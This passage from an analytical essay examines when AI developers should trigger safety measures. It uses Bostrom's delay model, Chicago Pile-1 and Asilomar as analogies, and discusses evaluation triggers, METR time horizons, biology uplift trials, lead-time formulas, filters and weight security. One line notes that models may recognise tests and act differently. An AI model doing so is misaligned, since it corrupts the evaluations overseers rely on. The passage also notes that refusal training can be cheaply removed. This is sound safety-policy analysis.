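*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about three years for a starting risk of 20% and about seven years for 50%. At 5%, the expression in brackets is below one, so it is best to launch at once. The best delay is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

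Bostrom then let the rate of safety progress vary. He expected safety work to advance moderately before AGI exists, very quickly for some weeks or months once researchers have the real system to test, fairly quickly for about another year, and more slowly after that. Time is then most valuable between building the system and releasing it widely. Under many of his assumptions, the best pause at that stage lasts months or a few years, and in some scenarios it is worth hurrying to reach that stage. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

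This argument supports delaying deployment but gives little support to delaying safeguards. Bostrom expects researchers to make their fastest progress by running the new system in constrained environments, so the constraints have to be ready when the system is. He assumes the burst of progress rather than measuring it. The last stretch before release would be much less useful if the system could mislead its testers or if thieves could steal it from the laboratory.

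The pause would also come when competition was most intense. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, since this requires no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A developer three months ahead would lose first place if it paused for a year, unless its competitors paused too. He suggests that American and Chinese projects might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors. He also warns that pausing too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters.

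In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström read Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of the disagreement depends on whether future generations count. Bostrom left them out of this paper, but he showed in 2003 that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction. He says the new analysis does not support any particular policy on its own.

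### Chicago Pile-1

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago. They had to watch for the critical point, at which fissions release enough neutrons to keep the reaction going.

The physicists knew what to measure to tell how close the pile was to the critical point. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, describes how they built the pile in layers and recorded the neutron activity near its centre each night. This activity rises towards infinity at the critical point, so they divided the square of the pile's effective radius by it to get a number that would fall to zero there. The number was 270 at layer 25, 149 at layer 36, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. A straight line through the last two readings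 reaches zero just before layer 56, and Fermi put the critical point at about the 56th layer. A line through the readings at layers 25 and 36 would have reached zero around layer 50, so a simple forecast from the earlier data would have erred on the safe side by putting the critical point too early.

Calculations made before construction were much less accurate. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account of the bomb project, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height required by the most cautious estimates. If the team had planned to install its controls at nine-tenths of that height, they would have come too late. The physicists inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, well before the critical layer. Any one strip could stop the reaction, and the team removed them once a day to check its progress.

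The Chicago Pile-1 team also had time to react. With all the cadmium out, the intensity of the reaction doubled only about once a minute, because fission releases a small share of its neutrons after a delay. Fermi, in *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, recalled that the team had tested thirty smaller piles and rehearsed its safety precautions. On the day, it had an automatic set of control rods, a weighted emergency rod on a rope, a rod that a physicist moved by hand, and a squad ready to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. At 11:35 a.m. the automatic rods went in because the team had set the safety point too low. The team broke for lunch and resumed the experiment at 2:30. A false alarm that delays an experiment by three hours is much easier to tolerate than one that halts a company's main product.

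On the previous evening, the physicists Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson measured the finished pile and were certain that it would run if they withdrew the rods. They were tempted to start it, but they had agreed to wait for Fermi and the others, so they locked the rods in place, as Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success* recounts. Still, the project was less cautious about location, relying on Fermi's confidence in the controls instead of distance. It put the pile in the middle of a university campus after he gave assurances that an accident was very unlikely, according to the Nuclear Museum.

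### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, but they had no equivalent of Fermi's readings. They could not tell which experiment might create a dangerous microbe, and nobody could retrieve a microbe once it had spread. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to voluntarily halt two kinds of work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains that one kind gave bacteria types of resistance their species did not already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can pass between bacteria.

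In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on how to resume recombinant DNA research (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules that set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory precautions to ultrasecure facilities for work such as experiments with animal tumour viruses. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the experiments thought to be most dangerous remained prohibited.

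The rules soon looked too strict. Donald Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was to cause an epidemic. In January 1979 the NIH exempted many experiments and reduced containment for others. A year later it relaxed the requirements for some experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

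The delay had a downside. Fredrickson described the rules as practically frozen for two and a half years, while the science "expanded impatiently within". The NIH had not included a procedure for revising them, and every change had to get through hearings, environmental reviews and disputes over process. Precautions, like technologies, can become entrenched. The 1979 version provided for continuous revision of the rules and even for their eventual abolition.

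Fredrickson nevertheless thought the scientists had been right to stop and then proceed with caution, and that the initial response to such uncertainty should be the same in future. Biologists could resume a delayed experiment, but might have had no remedy for an escaped pathogen. *Social Control of Technological Risks* leaves open the possibility that the decision to proceed was a gamble that happened to turn out well, since nobody could calculate the risk. It also notes that scientific research is unusually easy to control, because public agencies fund much of it and the researchers belong to small, closely connected groups. A privately funded AI race lacks both of these advantages.

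### Conditions for waiting

At Chicago, the team could safely leave the cadmium out of the first layers because the strips were ready and the readings showed how far away the danger was. A developer that defers a safeguard has to notice when its system becomes dangerous, have the safeguard working in time, and be willing to use it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its next system will be dangerous. If each of the three steps has a 99% chance of success, all three will succeed about 97% of the time. The overall chance of harm is then about 0.3%, above the 0.2% limit in the earlier example. If each step has a 99.5% chance of success, the chance of harm falls to about 0.15%, just low enough to make waiting reasonable.

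When the possible harm is severe and irreversible, waiting is therefore sound only under demanding conditions:

- A measurement gives warning before the danger arrives, and either a tested theory or long experience connects the two.
- The developer has already built the safeguard and tried it out, so that only activation remains.
- The safeguard takes effect faster than the danger grows, with a margin for error.
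- The people in charge have agreed on the response beforehand, and commercial pressure cannot easily overturn it.
- Waiting saves a substantial sum or produces knowledge that the developer could not get with the safeguard running.

The conditions for waiting can be looser if the harm is small, gradual or easy to repair, as with many ordinary software faults. If the harm could be catastrophic and no reliable warning exists, it is safer to follow the biologists' order, starting with strict containment and relaxing it as evidence arrives. Developers who do this should decide at the outset what evidence would justify relaxing the rules and who may approve the change. Otherwise, they may spend years under restrictions they no longer need.

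## How is the dangerous stage recognised?

Fermi's team could take a reading each night and predict the layer at which its pile would start a chain reaction. AI developers have no measurement as good. They have to name a capability that would be dangerous, find something measurable that goes with it, and decide which result will trigger the promised safeguards. A mistake at any of these steps can delay the safeguards or prevent them from being triggered at all.

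### Choosing a capability to watch for

The companies that published the first thresholds in 2023 and 2024 gave little explanation of how they had chosen them. Holden Karnofsky, who also wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments, tried to supply a method. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls a capability threshold a "tripwire" and proposes five criteria for a good one:

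- There is a plausible account of how a widely available model with this capability would add to the risks society already faces.
- The safeguards against it may be difficult, so that developers need to prepare them in advance.
- Without those safeguards, there is a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a very demanding test.
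- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

Karnofsky thinks developers can add protections that take little effort as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible, so a filter that takes a week to build needs no threshold. The damage estimate also has to allow for how people would respond to the first incidents. If criminals began to use a model for large-scale fraud, banks might improve their defences before the losses became enormous, so fraud could fail the test even though it is a real harm.

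Karnofsky's six candidates include helping a non-expert to make and release a biological or chemical weapon, greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws, and automating or greatly accelerating AI research. He presented them as a sketch. No one had yet published an in-depth analysis of how any of the six would lead to a catastrophe.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

If every dangerous model would pass an easy test, a model that fails it does not have the dangerous capability. Passing does not show that a model is dangerous, because harmless models may pass too.

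Suppose that one in ten new models is dangerous, and that 99% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass a virology quiz. A model that fails has only about a 0.3% chance of being dangerous. A model that passes has about a 15% chance, not much higher than the original 10%. As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass too. Once 95% of them do, the same quiz is almost useless, because a pass leaves the chance at about 10% and fewer than one model in twenty fails.

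To show that a model is above a threshold, a developer needs a test that harmless models fail. Karnofsky proposes designing "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In his example, the model would have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction. If a model passed, no practical test would remain that could show it was not dangerous. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act, even though the pass would not prove that the model was dangerous in the outside world.

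Limit evals also help designers of cheaper tests decide what to measure. Any skill a model needs to pass the limit eval can be tested separately, and a model that lacks the skill is probably below the threshold. This reasoning depends on good elicitation, since a model that has the skill may still fail because the tester prompted it badly or, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report*, because it can tell a test from real use.

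Tests that can still rule out a capability are becoming expensive. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, cost about $100,000 to create, which shocked many academics in 2024. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the price of a harder test made up of 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task to establish how long it takes would require 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

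Many models will be too capable for the easy tests to rule out danger, but the hard tests will not show that they are dangerous. A developer that promised to add safeguards once tests show danger would add none to these models, while one that promised to add safeguards unless tests show safety would add them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

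### Six kinds of trigger

The available triggers differ in how early they give a result and in what they overlook.

| Trigger | When the result arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training begins | Gains from better methods |
| Benchmark scores | Within hours or days | Practical skills that the questions do not cover |
| Expert red-teaming | After days or weeks | Weaknesses that the experts have no time to find |
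| Uplift trials | After months | Modest effects, and anything newer models can do |
| Length of task completed | After a week or two | Untidy work with no checkable answer |
| Observed incidents | After misuse has begun | Misuse that nobody detects, and a first catastrophe |

Compute appeals to lawmakers as a measure because a developer can calculate it in advance and an inspector can check it without understanding the model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that. The count covers all stages of training, including later tuning, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*.

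A regulator who looked only for models trained with 10²⁶ operations would have missed some of the year's most important models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. The threshold might therefore cover the strongest models for now, but it will become less effective if methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and be just as capable of harm. Anthropic's measure of effective compute corrects for this, but the company must first estimate how much its methods have improved.

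In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a trigger that does reflect better methods. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a particular milestone. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better.

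Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is rewarded for successfully writing code and solving problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists some of the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A developer could also shift its model's loss by changing the training mix or the test format. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models more capable.

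In expert red-teaming, specialists attack a model to find out what harmful help it will give. Unlike a fixed list of questions, they can follow up a worrying answer. Failed attempts are less informative than successful ones. If 30 independent attempts to extract dangerous help all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, and a determined user might try hundreds of times. Successful attempts also need interpreting, because an expert recognises useful answers that a novice might miss.

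Incidents involve real people with real aims, so they are less artificial than tests. Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence, much of it from AI companies' security analyses, that criminals and groups associated with states use AI in cyberattacks. Incidents can be a reasonable trigger for safety measures when harms start small and leave traces, but they are a poor one for an engineered pandemic, where the first incident could be the catastrophe. A developer also sees only the misuse that passes through its own servers, so it can miss misuse by someone who has stolen a model's weights and runs them elsewhere.

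### The biological-weapons threshold

The wording of this threshold was vague from the start. In the versions that Karnofsky collected in 2024, Google DeepMind referred to a model "significantly enabling" a non-expert to develop known biological threats, and OpenAI to "meaningfully improved assistance" for someone with basic training. The test in Anthropic's first policy was whether access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe. None of these phrases contains a number. A model that raised an amateur's chance of success from 2% to 4% would have doubled it but added only two percentage points, so the companies could have argued either way about whether the increase was significant.

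Vague wording did little harm while models were failing easy tests, since a model that knew almost no virology was below the threshold on any reading, but models improved quickly. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 through eight sets of biology questions, ten times each. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, a hard set, the best score rose more than fourfold over the period, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists.

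By February 2026, Anthropic had acknowledged that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low, but those tests alone were not enough to make a strong argument that the risk was high.

Testing people as they use the models gives more direct evidence of danger than testing the models alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Such tasks cannot measure the practical skill needed to grow cells and handle samples.

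*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before learning their group.

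The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

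Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The observed uplift on the main measure was therefore slightly negative, though a difference of one person means very little. More of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with AI also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

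The models may have given uplift that the trial failed to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. So few succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate suggests that uplift on a typical task was at most about 2.6 times, but no company had specified whether that was above its threshold.

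The ceiling also applies only to the people and models tested. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Better-trained users might have got more help from the same systems, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. But the trial may also overstate what novices could do in practice, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* objects to the focus on novices, arguing that help to experts comes first and matters more.

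The models also changed during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The paper appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. Claude Opus 4 was available from the start, and Anthropic had activated its new filters for that model a month earlier. If Anthropic had waited for this trial before deciding, it would have waited most of a year for an inconclusive answer about a model it had since replaced.

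Six days after the paper's date, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models had clearly approached a threshold but might or might not have crossed it. It had supported a large laboratory trial but found the results still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but its uncertainty made its case to them weak.

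Shorter trials would be even harder to interpret, because fewer novices would finish the tasks. Larger trials would detect smaller effects, but they cost more and still take months.

### Automated AI research

An AI that could do AI research might speed up progress towards every other dangerous capability, and in the extreme case could cause the hard takeoff that worried Yudkowsky. The ability to do AI research is in some ways easier to test than the ability to help with weapons, because researchers can give a model real programming tasks and check the results safely.

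METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It gives skilled professionals and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve to each model's results, which has this form:

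*P*(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*]

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model will complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do anything a person can do in two hours. METR's human testers start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or contractor would, and the tasks are self-contained, with results that a computer can score. Much ordinary work is messier, and METR has found that models do worse on it.

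The horizon is useful as a trigger because it rises fairly steadily and so can be forecast. It was about an hour in March 2025. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

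She also noted that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR later reported, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take about 13 months. A developer with a trigger of 20 hours could not have told whether the model was well short of it or far past it.

The interval was so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the models could not do. METR had acknowledged in January, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that relatively few remained. With so little evidence at the upper end, small choices in the analysis had large effects. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

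METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the models' abilities were still getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

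Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a trigger set at a particular number of hours could go off more than four months too early or too late.

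A larger difficulty is that research also requires judgement, such as deciding which question is worth pursuing. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend or forecast when models will catch up.

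In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues that METR's time horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, he put the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. If he is right, a trigger based on METR's tasks would go off early. That is safer than going off late, but a developer facing a costly pause could cite the same figures as a reason to ignore the trigger.

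Another approach is to measure whether AI research is speeding up. METR tried this inside Anthropic in October 2026. According to a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to three times. It also concluded that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. This approach doesn't depend on whether a test resembles real work, but it can detect an acceleration only after it has begun.

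Outsiders cannot easily check the finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

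## How far ahead of the danger must the trigger be set?

Even an accurate test is useless if the result comes too late to act on. A developer needs time to notice that a model has reached the trigger, and more time to get the safeguard working. The model may keep improving throughout, so the trigger has to be set low enough that the safeguard is working before the model becomes dangerous.

### The lead-time rule

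Suppose a developer tests its models every three months. In the worst case, a model reaches the trigger the day after a round of tests, and the next round doesn't start for about three months. That round takes a month, executives spend another month deciding what to do, and engineers need nine months to build the safeguard. These delays add up to about 14 months, so the lead time must be longer than that.

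If ability doubles every *d* months and the delays add up to *T* months, ability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) while the developer gets ready. The highest safe trigger is therefore:

trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−*T*/*d*)

Suppose that models become dangerous when their time horizon reaches 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported, it grows almost fifteenfold during the 14 months of delays, so the trigger must be set at 2.7 hours or lower. The trigger can be higher if progress is slower or if the developer has already built the safeguard, which cuts the delays to five months.

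| | Ability doubles every 3.6 months | Ability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard still to build (14 months) | 2.7 hours | 10 hours |
| Safeguard already built (5 months) | 15 hours | 24 hours |

In March 2025, the leading models could handle tasks of about an hour. If that length had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have passed 2.7 hours around August of that year. A developer following the rule would have had to start work on a safeguard against week-long projects at that point.

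Most of the delay is the nine months spent building the safeguard. Testing every week instead of every three months would raise the first trigger only from 2.7 hours to about 4.6, while having the safeguard ready would raise it to 15. A firm commitment to pause would also raise it to 15, provided ability stops growing once the executives have decided, because it would then not grow while the safeguard is built. But the developer would have to hold back for those nine months, and the pause would have to cover better tools and tuning as well as new training runs.

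### What the formula assumes

The developer has to know the doubling time. If it expected ability to double every seven months and set the trigger at 10 hours, but ability actually doubled every 3.6 months, its models would reach 40 hours in just over seven months rather than the expected 14. The safeguard would be almost seven months late.

The formula also assumes that the pace of progress stays the same, which is doubtful if AI begins to speed up AI research. If progress became twice as fast when a model reached the 2.7-hour trigger, the 14 months of lead time would shrink to seven. To keep 14 months at the faster pace, the developer would have needed to set the trigger at 11 minutes. The formula also treats progress as smooth, but a single new model could pass both the trigger and the dangerous level.

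ErnestScribbler thought METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. To allow for that error as well, the developer would have to lower the trigger from 2.7 hours to 1.2. The 40-hour figure is only an assumption, and if the danger began at 20 hours, every trigger in the table would halve.

Finally, the formula assumes the delays are known. Engineers can shorten them by starting on a design before the executives decide, but software projects often overrun. If building took 15 months instead of nine, the trigger would fall to about 50 minutes. A developer unsure of these figures should choose a low trigger, even though it may then pay for some safeguards before it needs them.

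### The buffers companies have used

A company that promises to pause can use a smaller safety buffer, because the buffer has to last only until the pause begins. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer of this kind, meant to let training continue safely during the tests.

How many months such a buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic gave ninefold annual growth in effective compute as an example of normal progress, and 81-fold as an example of progress at twice the speed. At the normal pace, sixfold growth takes almost ten months. Up to three months could pass before the next scheduled test, which would leave nearly seven for everything else. At twice the speed, sixfold growth takes about five months, which could leave less than two after the same wait. That may be long enough to run the tests and call a halt, but not to build a new set of filters.

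Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, allowed less time. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute, using "early warning evaluations" that a model would pass before it was within one such rise of a dangerous level. Google DeepMind (2024) said it would test often enough to have "notice before that threshold is reached", but a model that narrowly failed one test could be at the dangerous level by the next, leaving almost no notice. If safeguards were not ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* pointed out that the testing interval was an aim and not a commitment.

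In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days behind its own schedule, having used the time to improve its elicitation. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Better tests are worth having, but a longer interval requires an earlier trigger. In the example above, three more months of delay would lower the trigger from 2.7 hours to 1.5.

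The version of the policy in force in May 2025 required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in tuning or tools. It set no fixed buffer. Anthropic aimed to finish testing and decide within about a month. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

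Anthropic also set an early checkpoint for automated AI research, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by then. If the danger began at 40 hours and ability doubled every 3.6 months, a checkpoint at two hours would give almost 16 months' notice, and one at eight hours just over eight months. A safeguard with 14 months of delays would be ready in time only if Anthropic used the lower end of its range.

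| Policy | When the company tests or reports | Margin before the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months | About sixfold |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every sixfold rise, and every 3 months of tuning | Sixfold, or 3 months of tuning |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Every fourfold rise, or after 6 months of tuning and better tools | No fixed size |
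| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Before a new model's first outside release, and after major gains | Adjustable |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Reports every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for riskier models | No fixed size |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which should flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment. The company may test more often or move these thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer too small, which is sensible because the right buffer depends on the pace. But it may also move a threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the danger is still distant, and outsiders have no fixed number to check that decision against. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed new, lower thresholds for less severe risks but criticised the continued reliance on internal judgement.

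Anthropic's July 2026 schedule requires it to publish analyses at regular dates. It must also publish an extra one when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. The extra analyses matter because a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months more than triples in six months.

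Other companies' schedules vary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve companies' policies addressed when to test. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to test every quarter, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold, while Microsoft promised a first round of checks at least every six months. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, deferred its full set of dangerous-capability evaluations until a model scored above 50% on a coding benchmark. The time needed to write those tests then adds to the delay, although Magic promised to halt development if they were not ready.

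### Filters, security and training data

Some safeguards take less time to build than the nine months in the example, and others take far longer. Filters are among the easiest to add late, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can check every request and answer. Anthropic said it could block some answers, pass certain subjects to a weaker model, or make its monitoring more sensitive if a model needed stronger protection before the full system was ready. These stopgaps are quick to apply but likely to inconvenience more legitimate users.

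A complete system takes longer. In October 2024, Anthropic was building one with four layers:

- access controls, including checks on customers who wanted looser filters
- classifiers, which are AI models that screen requests and answers as they appear
- slower monitoring that examines suspicious exchanges in more depth
- procedures for finding and closing loopholes

Anthropic activated its new filters seven months later, in May 2025. More reliable protection may take much longer. In 2024, Google DeepMind said that how to be highly confident nobody could access a dangerous capability was an open research problem.

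A filter protects only the copy of the model that the developer controls, because a thief can run stolen weights without it. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not solve this. Anthropic thought that someone could almost certainly undo such training for less than 1% of the original training cost. A developer that publishes its weights has the same problem from the day of release, so it must finish any safeguard it relies on before then. If the model stays private, protection against theft must be ready even earlier, by the time training has produced weights worth stealing.

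RAND grades this protection from SL1 to SL5. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, writes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that the lower levels roughly match ordinary commercial practice and that SL3 should keep out hacking groups without state backing. SL4 and SL5 are meant to deter states, but Painter says experts disagree about whether a company can do this at all, or how long it could hold out.

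Even protection against non-state attackers takes a lot of staff. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. Small companies may find this much harder. Painter reports being told that a 30-person start-up might have to stop its research and move the whole team to security.

For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, but does not promise to reach that level alone. SL5, which RAND calls "currently not possible", is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable state attackers. According to Anthropic, RAND expects SL5 to require help from national security agencies. In 2024, Google DeepMind described a level of security roughly equal to SL5. Staff would generally have no access to the weights, even with a colleague's approval,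 and the models would run on dedicated hardware, with chips designed to keep data hidden while they process it.

A company cannot install such a system at a few months' notice, because it may need new chips and data centres as well as new software. If the work takes three years and the other delays add five months, then with a doubling time of 3.6 months the formula puts the trigger at tasks that take a person about one minute. In practice, the company would have to start immediately, without waiting for test results. Anthropic had begun what it calls "moonshot" research projects on security by April 2026, but nobody can say when they will produce a defence that works against states.

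Capability thresholds can still help with safeguards that take a long time to build, by persuading a company to start early. In Painter's experience, executives tend to see security as separate from building better models. Once they have agreed that a future model cannot go ahead without stronger security, they realise that security work could delay their products, and they hire more people to do it. This works only if they plan ahead, because a company that starts hiring when a model reaches the threshold will be years late.

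The Carnegie primer noted that a developer has to remove dangerous material from the training data before a training run starts. Testing the finished model can lead to a safer successor, but it cannot change the data the tested model learned from. To filter that data in time, the developer has to act on results from an earlier model or on a forecast. Anthropic planned to forecast each new model's abilities before training it, but only to inform its executives and board, and it did not commit to acting on the forecasts.

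### Does safety have to come first?

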